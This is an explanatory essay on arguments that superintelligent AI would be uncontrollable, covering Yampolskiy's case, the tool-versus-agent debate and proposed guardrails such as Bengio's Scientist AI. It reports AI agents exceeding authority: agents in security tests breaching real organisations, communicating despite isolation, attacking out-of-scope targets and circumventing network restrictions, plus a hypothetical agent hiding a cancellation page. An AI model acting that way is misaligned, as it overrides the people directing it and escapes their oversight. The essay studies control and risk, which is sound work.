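# Arguments that superintelligent AI would be uncontrollable and could cause suffering or loss of meaning

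## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do work that takes intelligence when people do it. The AI control problem is how people could keep directing, correcting and stopping such a machine once it became more capable than they are. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, acknowledges in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that most researchers who worry about AI safety think the problem is solvable. He thinks it has no solution, and that people should therefore never build a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Such a machine might kill everyone, keep people alive in torment, or leave them comfortable but with nothing meaningful to do.

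Other people have argued for parts of this case since the 1950s, and some parts are much better supported than others. Much of the weakness comes from confusing the claim that nobody can guarantee control with the claim that control will fail. Defining some terms helps show where this happens.

### The terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task, however well it does it. Examples are a program that plays tic-tac-toe and a system that predicts how proteins fold. General AI (AGI, for artificial general intelligence) can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition, quoted in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), covers "virtually all domains of interest". Yampolskiy sets a slightly higher bar in a 2024 interview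 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Lex Fridman Podcast), requiring superiority to all humans in all domains, but the difference matters little here.

A tool answers or computes when someone asks, and that person decides what to do. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself.

Control means people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI, whatever it would otherwise do. An aligned AI has goals that fit what people want or value, so it behaves well even when nobody compels it to. Usage varies, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats alignment as the control problem in a wider sense. But either can exist without the other. A hostile AI is under control while it is sealed in a room, and an AI with admirable goals might still refuse to let anyone switch it off.

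Yampolskiy quotes Worley's formal definition of alignment. Let H(x) be the value that people place on an outcome x, and A(x) the value that the AI places on it. The AI is aligned with people if, for every pair of outcomes x and y, H(x) ≤ H(y) implies A(x) ≤ A(y). That is, whenever people rate y at least as highly as x, so does the AI. The definition is precise but, taken literally, too weak, because an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies it. It also assumes that humanity has one consistent ranking of outcomes, which Worley himself doubted.

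Yampolskiy's own statement of the control problem is less formal. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own, so a solution has to deliver safety, control and benefit together. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving its own design, and leaves easier cases to later work because, he argues, anyone who could solve the hardest case could handle the easier ones. This reasoning works for solutions but not for proofs of impossibility. Even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may still be able to control a more modest system. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully control a tic-tac-toe program by checking its source code.

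The most important distinction is between guaranteed control, which is certain never to fail, and practical control, which keeps the chance of catastrophic failure below some stated level. Yampolskiy argues that guaranteed control is impossible. He argues that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", and concludes that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI". In interviews he compares guaranteed control to a perpetual motion machine, saying that a "perpetual safety machine" would have to run for a hundred years or more without a single mistake.

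The gap between guaranteed and practical control depends on how the risk of failure changes over time. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal error. The chance of getting through all thousand is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent, and it approaches zero if the rewriting never stops. The perpetual-machine analogy is sound in this respect, since a small risk that never shrinks does add up to near-certain failure. But if the first rewrite carries a 1 per cent risk and the risk halves each time, the total stays below 2 per cent however long the process runs. That isn't guaranteed control, but it might be practical control, depending on how much risk people are willing to bear. A proof that the risk is never zero doesn't show which of these patterns a real system would follow.

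### The case in premises

With these terms in hand, the whole case runs as follows.

1. Unless people decide otherwise, they will build a superintelligence.
2. They will build it as an agent.
3. Nobody can fully predict what it will do, or verify beforehand that it is safe.
4. Obedience and safety conflict: an AI that follows every order will follow harmful ones, and an AI that overrules harmful orders has taken the decision out of human hands.
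5. Its goals may diverge from people's goals, and it may resist their attempts to correct it.
6. The possible outcomes include human extinction, suffering on a vast scale, and the loss of what gives human lives meaning.
7. Therefore, people should not build it.

Yampolskiy sorts the outcomes into three kinds, most plainly on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Existential risk, as he uses the phrase, is the risk that everyone dies; the usual definition also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Suffering risk (s-risk) is the risk of a world in which, in his words, "everyone wishes they were dead". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes suffering that could vastly exceed all the suffering in human history, with artificial minds among the possible victims if such minds can feel. Meaning risk, which Yampolskiy calls "ikigai risk" after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, is the risk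 that people survive but lose what makes their lives worth living to them, because machines do everything better.

The prediction that people will build a superintelligence makes the argument more urgent, but the conclusion does not depend on it. A thing can be wrong to build even if nobody is building it, and if construction were strictly inevitable, there would be little point in telling anyone to refrain. Some critics reply that people will have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs their argument as a series of checkpoints: whether to build a superintelligence at all, whether to hand over the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. Yampolskiy can accept the first checkpoint, since he recommends stopping there, but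 he has to deny that intervening at the later ones would work.

The premise about agents limits the conclusion to agents. Claims about diverging goals and resistance make much less sense for a system that predicts protein structures on request than for one that pursues goals. Yampolskiy therefore exempts narrow tools from his prohibition, including those that outperform every human at their one task.

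The premises about prediction and about obedience separately support the same intermediate conclusion, that nobody can guarantee control, and the case needs only one of them. Yampolskiy writes that "[j]ust one argument would suffice" and offers many because any single proof might contain an error. Refuting one of his impossibility arguments therefore does not refute the case. However, adding more arguments for the intermediate conclusion does not establish the rest of the case.

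An AI that nobody can predict might still treat people well, so the argument needs the premise about diverging goals and resistance to get from loss of control to catastrophe. Yampolskiy concedes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. He must add that the AI's goals would clash with human survival or welfare, and that people could not fix the problem once they noticed it. Catastrophe could also come from a malicious user. The premise is only that an AI's goals *may* clash with ours in a way we can't correct, so catastrophe is possible, but the argument does not establish how likely it is.

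Extinction alone would be bad enough to support the conclusion, and the possibility of vast suffering adds to the harm at stake. Unlike these outcomes, meaning risk does not depend on losing control. A perfectly obedient superintelligence that did every job better than any person could also cause it. Meaning risk is therefore a separate reason not to build superintelligence, and it would hold even if control were flawless.

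The argument also needs a premise that the list omits, a standard of acceptable risk. Without one, it does not follow from "nobody can guarantee control" and "the result could be catastrophic" that people should not build superintelligence. The standard might be that where a failure could be permanent and total, people should build only if they can guarantee control. Yampolskiy accepts such a standard, writing that with existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". His main reason is that people would get only one chance. Someone who loses a password to a hacker can get a new one, but a species that loses control of a superintelligence cannot try again.

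The difference between guaranteed and practical control matters for this missing premise. Under a weaker standard, such as allowing people to build a superintelligence if the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, the impossibility arguments no longer settle the matter, and one would need evidence about how large the risk is. The standard gets less discussion than the proofs, which is perhaps unsurprising. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break the arguments in a large set of podcast interviews into their premises, and found that speakers left 42.5 per cent of their evaluative premises unstated, a higher share than for any other type.

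### Where the case came from

The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control "at some stage", according to the timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He argued that such machines act faster than people can follow, so people may learn that they should have switched one off only when it is too late. He also saw a conflict between obedience and ability, which he compared to a slaveholder's wish for a slave both clever and docile: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener allowed that people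 might in principle come to understand any machine they could make, but he worried that they would do so too late. He described a practical limit on control and offered no proof that control is impossible.

Good (1966), an article often dated to 1965, described how machines might become far more intelligent than people. The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His article opens with the claim that human survival depends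 on building such a machine early, a sentence that, according to Gizmodo, later writers nearly always leave out.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated Good's proviso as a separate problem. Bostrom divided proposed control methods into those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape what it is motivated to do. He also argued that once an unfriendly superintelligence existed, it would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites him for the view, common among those who expect extinction, that switching on an unaligned superintelligence is irreversible.

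In 2020, Yampolskiy added the word "impossible" to the argument. He complained that researchers had put great effort into the control problem without first showing that it had a solution, and he collected impossibility results from control theory, computer science (including the undecidability of general questions about what programs will do) and several other fields. His recommendations were fairly mild. He asked people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and to spend more on safety research, since effort could still make AI safer. Yampolskiy (2024), *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, discusses the alleged impossibilities one at a time. The publisher's announcement, carried in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?*, took the firmer position that people should not develop AI without proof that they can control it. By September 2026, on the podcast The Great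 Simplification, Yampolskiy was calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, a considerably stronger recommendation than in 2020, though based on much the same reasoning.

### Who else holds parts of it

Several well-known researchers share Yampolskiy's alarm, and it is easy to count them as supporters of his whole case. Most of them are not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), come closest to Yampolskiy in tone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. That claim is very strong, but it is limited to current understanding and methods. In passages that Yampolskiy himself quotes, Yudkowsky says that building a friendly AI should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice", and that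 he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances given 200 years and no penalty for failed attempts. Yudkowsky also says that by "impossible" he has always meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that there is a mathematical proof, which is what Yampolskiy is after.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, takes the danger of misspecified goals seriously and proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. He has called solving the safety problem well enough to proceed "feasible but not easy". Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, has concentrated on agency. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes his proposed "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate whether an agent's next action might break a safety rule, and block the action if so.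 His proposal suggests that he thinks the problem can be solved. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent and, in April 2024, putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. Even the higher estimate leaves a substantial chance that control succeeds.

Yampolskiy's own figure, which interviewers usually report as above 99 per cent, is a different kind of estimate. He said on The Great Simplification that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", much as one would put the odds of a perpetual motion machine at zero. The figure therefore follows from his argument and is not further evidence for it. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI in 2023, was more hesitant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*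 (2026) reports that she found it hard to justify extreme confidence either that the risk is large or that there is none.

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is achievable, and takes the lack of a proof as a warning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom he quotes, draws a different lesson from the same lack of proof. He argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is, unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Yampolskiy is more persuasive on what to build next, and Christiano on whether a solution exists.

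Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, disagrees with Yampolskiy and thinks fears of extinction are overblown. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's reasoning and found that both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. In the paper's summary, Yampolskiy concludes that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee, while LeCun concludes that gradual development and countermeasures make the risks manageable. Both conclusions could be right, provided that practical control is enough and that the first serious failure leaves people able to try again.

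## From AI tools to AI agents

A tool that delivered what people hope to get from superintelligence would fall outside Yampolskiy's argument, which is about agents. People could then accept much of his reasoning and still build something far more capable than themselves. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether such a tool is possible and whether people would be content with it.

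### One task, done two ways

Suppose the head of a coffee subscription company asks an AI to raise the company's profit. If the AI is a tool, it returns a report, which might list a 4 per cent price rise, a cheaper freight contract and the closure of a warehouse, with the expected gain and main risks of each. She signs the freight contract, puts off the price rise, and rejects the closure because 30 people would lose their jobs. The report may contain a bad forecast, and a more ruthless executive might have closed the warehouse, but nothing happens unless a person chooses to act.

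An agent receives the same instruction, along with access to the company's email, accounts and website. It raises the price. More customers cancel, so it moves the cancellation page to where few will find it. It also starts paying small suppliers 60 days late to earn interest on the money. Profit goes up, as she asked. She approved the goal but none of these steps, and she may first hear of them from a regulator. The agent needs no malice or superhuman ability to do this, only some freedom in how it pursues the goal and a goal that leaves out things she cares about.

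The change also makes responsibility for harm less clear. Commentators have described generative AI as a tool whose harm depends on its user, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats an agent as an actor in its own right, with the developer as a third party to the relationship between the agent and the person it works for. An agent may take a harmful step that neither the user nor the developer chose, and the law, which developed around human operators, does not yet settle who is responsible for it.

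*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some states of the world over others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge). A chess program is goal-directed because it plays to win, but its only actions are chess moves and its knowledge is limited to chess. The researchers claim that loss of control requires all three properties, so removing any one should remove most of the danger. Proposals to build AI tools instead of agents aim to keep intelligence and do without affordances and goal-directedness.

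### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, did not recommend donations to the organisation now called MIRI. MIRI's researchers hoped to design a superintelligent agent with provably friendly goals. Karnofsky thought this reckless. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He shared much of Yampolskiy's distrust of guarantees but concluded that people should build a different kind of machine.

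Karnofsky modelled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which scores many possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his scheme, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of A and the other actions that scored well, while the agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can choose to print the answer instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky expected general AI to work this way by default, since nearly all software he knew of could do so.

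He also responded to the obvious objections. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting them. People who want the AI to improve itself can run the improvement for a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. Someone who launches an agent to gain power over rivals has already abandoned caution and is unlikely to bother with a theory of friendly goals, so the remedy is security against such people.

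Yudkowsky replied the same year. His main objection was that "summarises" involves a second, unstated optimisation problem. A program has to select one explanation out of a vast number, so it needs a standard for choosing. If the standard is how good the results are, a false forecast can score well, because the head of the coffee company might act on it in a way that raises profit. If the standard is how accurate her beliefs become, the program is still choosing its words for their effect on her mind. Someone has to specify the standard correctly, which is the same sort of problem that friendly agents pose.

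He also doubted that the calculation would stay simple. No planner can examine every possible action, so a powerful one must find shortcuts. People needed about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to find a program that solves any position within 20. To outdo them, a tool would have to do original research and write its own code. People might also be unable to check its answers without acting on them. If it offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a biologist may have to try it to find out.

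Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool can mislead people without anyone intending it, but not that a tool is as dangerous as an agent with the same abilities. Someone who reads a misleading report can still wait, ask for a second opinion or do nothing, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that Karnofsky's suggestion might turn out to be right. His argument about software was stronger. Engineers leave out human approval when it would take too long, so cars adjust their own stability and trading programs place orders within microseconds without asking anyone.

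### Competition and performance

The pseudonymous writer Gwern generalized this observation in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would outcompete them commercially.

The commercial half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a human check takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading firm's delay, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed. Suppose the coffee company's AI works out a new price in one minute and then waits 59 minutes for approval. A better AI saves at most one minute in the hour, while dropping the approval makes the process 60 times faster. So as the AI improves, the human check becomes the main source of delay.

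People may also stop contributing to an AI tool's decisions. If they approve whatever it proposes, the tool is in effect an agent. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among the program's suggestions. Gwern reports that by around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

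*Tools want to become agents* adds that when you ask a tool for the best plan using the resources you have, the AI itself is one of your best resources. For the coffee company, the top recommendation may well be to let the AI set the prices. The head can decline, but she asked for the most profitable plan, and her competitors may accept similar advice.

Gwern's more ambitious claim, about intelligence, is that the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This is because an agent can do anything a tool can do by taking no action except answering. The agent should often perform better, because a system that chooses what to look at next learns faster than one that takes data as they come. For example, researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed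 design would need.

Gwern uses "action" too broadly, counting a neural network that gives extra weight to one part of an image as taking an internal action. That network has no access to outside resources, such as a bank account, and no preferences about the future. Choosing data well is useful, but it doesn't require the long-range goals that make agents dangerous. Large language models also count against the claim, since developers gave them much of their general ability by training them to predict existing text, without any action in the world.

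Language models are also evidence against the view that AI tools will remain only tools. Gwern remarked that the idea of agents arising inside tools had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model, imitated agents very well just by predicting text. The text was written by people, who pursue goals, so a system that can predict what they would write can also predict what someone with a given goal would do next.

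### Many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejected the picture of superintelligence as a single mind. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", people get superhuman ability from a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. His standard example is a translation system, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but only to turn one text into another. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, they penalise any computation it uses for other ends, so its vast knowledge of the world need not come with plans to change it.

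Drexler also used the model to answer Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. Designing AI is a set of tasks, so some services can write algorithms, others can test them, and the whole collection can improve quickly without any one system rewriting itself. He concluded that people would gain little by adding a general self-modifying agent, since the services could already do whatever it could do for them.

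Drexler also had a partial answer to Yudkowsky. An advisory system can rank plans by how well they would turn out if the client adopted them, or it can rank messages by what happens after the client reads them. Suppose plan A would earn the coffee company £10 million but has a 30 per cent chance of acceptance if described honestly, while plan B would earn £6 million and has a 90 per cent chance. Ranking plans puts A first, while ranking honest messages puts B first, because its expected value is £5.4 million against £3 million for A. But a system that ranks messages also learns to oversell, since a glowing account of A that raises the chance of acceptance to 95 per cent is worth £9.5 million. Ranking plans doesn't reward this manipulation, so it removes one incentive to deceive, although Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

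He separated tactical decisions from strategic ones in competition generally. Markets and battlefields reward speed, so people will let AI make tactical decisions such as the hourly price of coffee. A strategic decision, such as whether to sell the company, can wait until the company's head has read the advice, and the stakes give her a reason to make it herself. This seems right for single decisions, but many tactical decisions can together settle a strategic one. If an agent sets every price and answers every customer for two years, the head may find that she can't run the company without it.

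Drexler wrote that services would carry "ample risks", including that they could help bad actors and anyone building a dangerous agent, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study. By 2023 he thought that language models had made general agents easier to develop than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. His model is still good evidence that superhuman ability does not require a superhuman agent, but it has been less accurate as a forecast of what people would choose to build.

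### Scientist AI

Bengio's "Scientist AI", the non-agentic system described in the previous section as a check on agents, is the most developed proposal of this kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls it an architectural bet in which developers would direct growing capability toward explanation and prediction, and away from open-ended action. In the 2025 design, one component generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. The design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and to limit what the system can do to outputting probabilities.

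Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tried to formalize the safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor learns from statements labelled with their source. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor must estimate whether the product is safe. This should keep it from adopting the aims of the people whose statements it learns from. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers never reward a prediction for what happens after they release it. The Predictor therefore has no incentive to distort its answers to influence events.

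Before anyone acts on an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the action would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. It blocks the action if the increase in log-odds exceeds a threshold α. Suppose an action would raise the probability of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The odds rise about tenfold, which is an increase of about 2.3 in natural log-odds, so the guardrail blocks the action if α is 1 and allows it if α is 3. The method offers a form of practical control because someone has to choose α, and therefore how much risk to accept.

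The paper's theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Roughly, a Predictor that let a catastrophe through would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries, and nothing in training pushes it towards that rare pattern. In a simplified version, if disaster needed 20 independent underestimates, each with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10 to the power 20. But if all 20 shared a single cause, the chance would be 10 per cent. The theorem assumes that coordinated deceptive errors are rare, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons for thinking so. They exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes from lack of data. If the data hold no sign of a new hazard, even an honest Predictor will miss it every time.

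Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification in September 2026 that he knew of no proposed solution or prototype that could scale. This is unfair to Scientist AI as a proposal, but it is fairer about prototypes, since the 2026 paper specifies what the labelling stage must achieve without supplying a finished algorithm for it. The current design would not satisfy him either. He exempts narrow tools because people can list their likely faults and test for them. For example, they can check that a flight-booking program never schedules a departure after the traveller needs to arrive. People cannot make such a list for a system capable of new physics, whether or not it is an agent.

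### Putting the predictor in a loop

A short program can turn a very capable, honest predictor into an agent by connecting it to the world. The program prompts the predictor for what an agent trying to raise the coffee company's profit would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. Each answer is still a prediction, not chosen to influence the outcome, but the combined system has a goal, a memory and the power to act, so it is an agent by any reasonable standard.

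Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, even inadvertently, by querying it repeatedly and executing its answers through outside software. Their 2026 paper likewise states that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent. The other proposals have the same weakness. Because Karnofsky separates calculating from executing, a programmer can switch from "summarise" to "execute" with a line or two of code, and anyone can chain Drexler's services together and give the chain an open-ended goal.

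Separating the predictor from the loop still helps. The loop's goal is written in ordinary program code, where an auditor can find it, whereas goals that arise during training lie somewhere among billions of numbers that nobody can read. The guardrail can also check each step before it happens. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before anything runs. For this to work, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards.

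The tool proposals answer one version of the agent premise, that a superintelligence would have to be an agent, but not the claim that people will make it one, because the guardrail protects only those who install it. For this reason, Bengio and his colleagues call for legislation and treaties alongside the technical work. A later section covers proposals to permit only narrow AI.

MIRI's researchers doubt that even careful developers will be able to keep choosing tools over agents, because they think superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. Part of their reasoning, given in *Aren’t AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, is that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that training it to be more effective on hard problems tends to make it more driven. One example is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken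 test. The argument is reasonable for systems trained by rewarding results. It applies less to predictors trained without such rewards, but companies are mostly not building those.

### How far the shift has gone

Commercial developers have largely chosen agents over tools. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls agents built on language models both the most capable and the riskiest current way to deploy AI, and notes that groups of them have begun to work across organisations. Developers now have a standard protocol for connecting agents to tools and data, and another for communication between agents. These protocols can confirm that an agent has technical authorisation, but they cannot establish who is legally responsible for it.

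METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the trend with a "time horizon". To find a model's 50 per cent horizon, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

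METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In its data, the horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR could report only "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure the newest models.

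These figures show that agents can now carry out much longer sequences of steps, and an agent could do something nobody approved at any step. However, the figures are based on a success rate that few employers would accept, on tasks defined clearly enough for METR to score. They also measure competence, so they aren't direct evidence of whether an agent stays within its instructions.

AI companies have also put agents to work on AI research, the activity that would drive Good's feedback loop. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that the leading laboratories more or less have a junior machine-learning researcher already, able to write code and run experiments, and he guessed they would reach general superintelligence "probably next year". The companies' own reports partly support his account. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research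 and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days, with people still setting the priorities.

An outside test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Research requires judgement about what is worth doing, and in this small sample the agents did not yet show enough of it.

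### When agents exceeded their authority

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had a legitimate task and used an unapproved method to try to do well at it, much as the coffee company's agent did with the cancellation page.

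Yampolskiy called the incident evidence for his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from any confinement. It is clear evidence that confinement trusted by experts can fail. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source only on 20 July, so the victim found out what had happened before the people running the test did. But OpenAI then contained the agents, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. An escape that people can detect and end is a serious failure of control, but not the permanent loss of control that Yampolskiy predicts for superintelligence.

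At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted its external security evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Because the tests were misconfigured, the breaches don't show agents defeating a properly built barrier. But competent people built the barrier wrongly and took months to disclose the result, and guaranteed control would require them never to make that kind of mistake.

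Simulations allow a cleaner comparison between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its security safeguards switched off. As The Next Web reported in September, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the opposite of what one would expect if more capable models were more restrained. However, two models in one scenario are too few to establish a trend, and the public version of Astra has safeguards that this one lacked.

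Yampolskiy responds to this kind of reassurance by asking what else agents have done that nobody has noticed. That's a fair question, since the known cases are only the ones people caught. But undetected incidents can't serve as evidence, and the detected ones involve agents overreaching on tasks that people had set. None of them shows an agent holding on to power against people who were trying to take it back. Experiments on shutdown, covered in a later section, are more relevant to that.

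OpenAI found another breach in September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught the fault before the model was public, and OpenAI could still withhold it because it was running on the company's own computers.

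## Whether people can predict and oversee a more intelligent system

OpenAI was able to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff recognised overreach in tests. Yampolskiy argues that people will lose this ability once an AI is more intelligent than they are, because they will be unable to predict its actions or understand its reasons. He relies on a short logical proof, a theorem about compression and two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Researchers have begun to measure how well weaker judges supervise stronger models.

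### The proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. If someone could, she could make the same decisions herself by doing whatever she predicted it would do, which would make her as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

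The step from predicting to being equally intelligent needs a restriction. Given a copy of a program, the same inputs and unlimited time, a clerk could work through the instructions by hand and predict every output without understanding any of it. Nobody would call the clerk a genius. The proof therefore has to exclude people who run a copy, although running a copy is how developers test AI in practice. (Such tests have their own weakness, which is that the copy meets only the situations the testers thought of.)

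Even with that restriction, the proof shows only that there is at least one decision a person can't predict. She might still predict 99 out of every 100. The one she misses could be a brilliant chess move or a lethal act, and the proof doesn't establish which.

Yampolskiy's own example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its developers didn't know which move it would make next, but they expected it to play to win. Someone playing a modern engine can predict that she will lose, based on the engine's goal and skill. She can also predict that it will make only legal moves, so each of its bishops will stay on squares of one colour. This second prediction depends only on the rules, so it would hold even if the engine were designed to lose. A person can therefore limit what an AI does without knowing its next move, or even its goal, provided she can impose rules that it can't break.

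Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes. He discusses "Vingean uncertainty", named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which means that as an agent becomes more intelligent, observers become less sure of its exact actions and surer of the result. He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable on a coarser scale even though the only way to work out their details is to run them. He replies that many paths lead to any goal, and most have harmful side effects. The head of the coffee company could have foreseen that profit would rise, but not that the agent would hide the cancellation page.

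This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on forecasting the outcome. It has less force against forecasts of what a system can't do, though these are only as good as people's knowledge of the rules. We know all the rules of chess, and we know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We understand human psychology far less well, so "it will never talk its guards into releasing it" is a much weaker forecast than the one about the bishop. MIRI's researchers use the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where an agent can win in ways that people wouldn't recognise as winning even if they glimpsed them in advance.

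### Explanations that are accurate or understandable

People who can't predict an AI's decision may not be able to understand it afterwards either. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. If the bank gives an applicant all 100 facts and the network's weights (the numbers that determine how the facts combine), she learns nothing useful. If the bank names only the two most important facts, she can follow the explanation, but it omits 98 others that may have changed the result.

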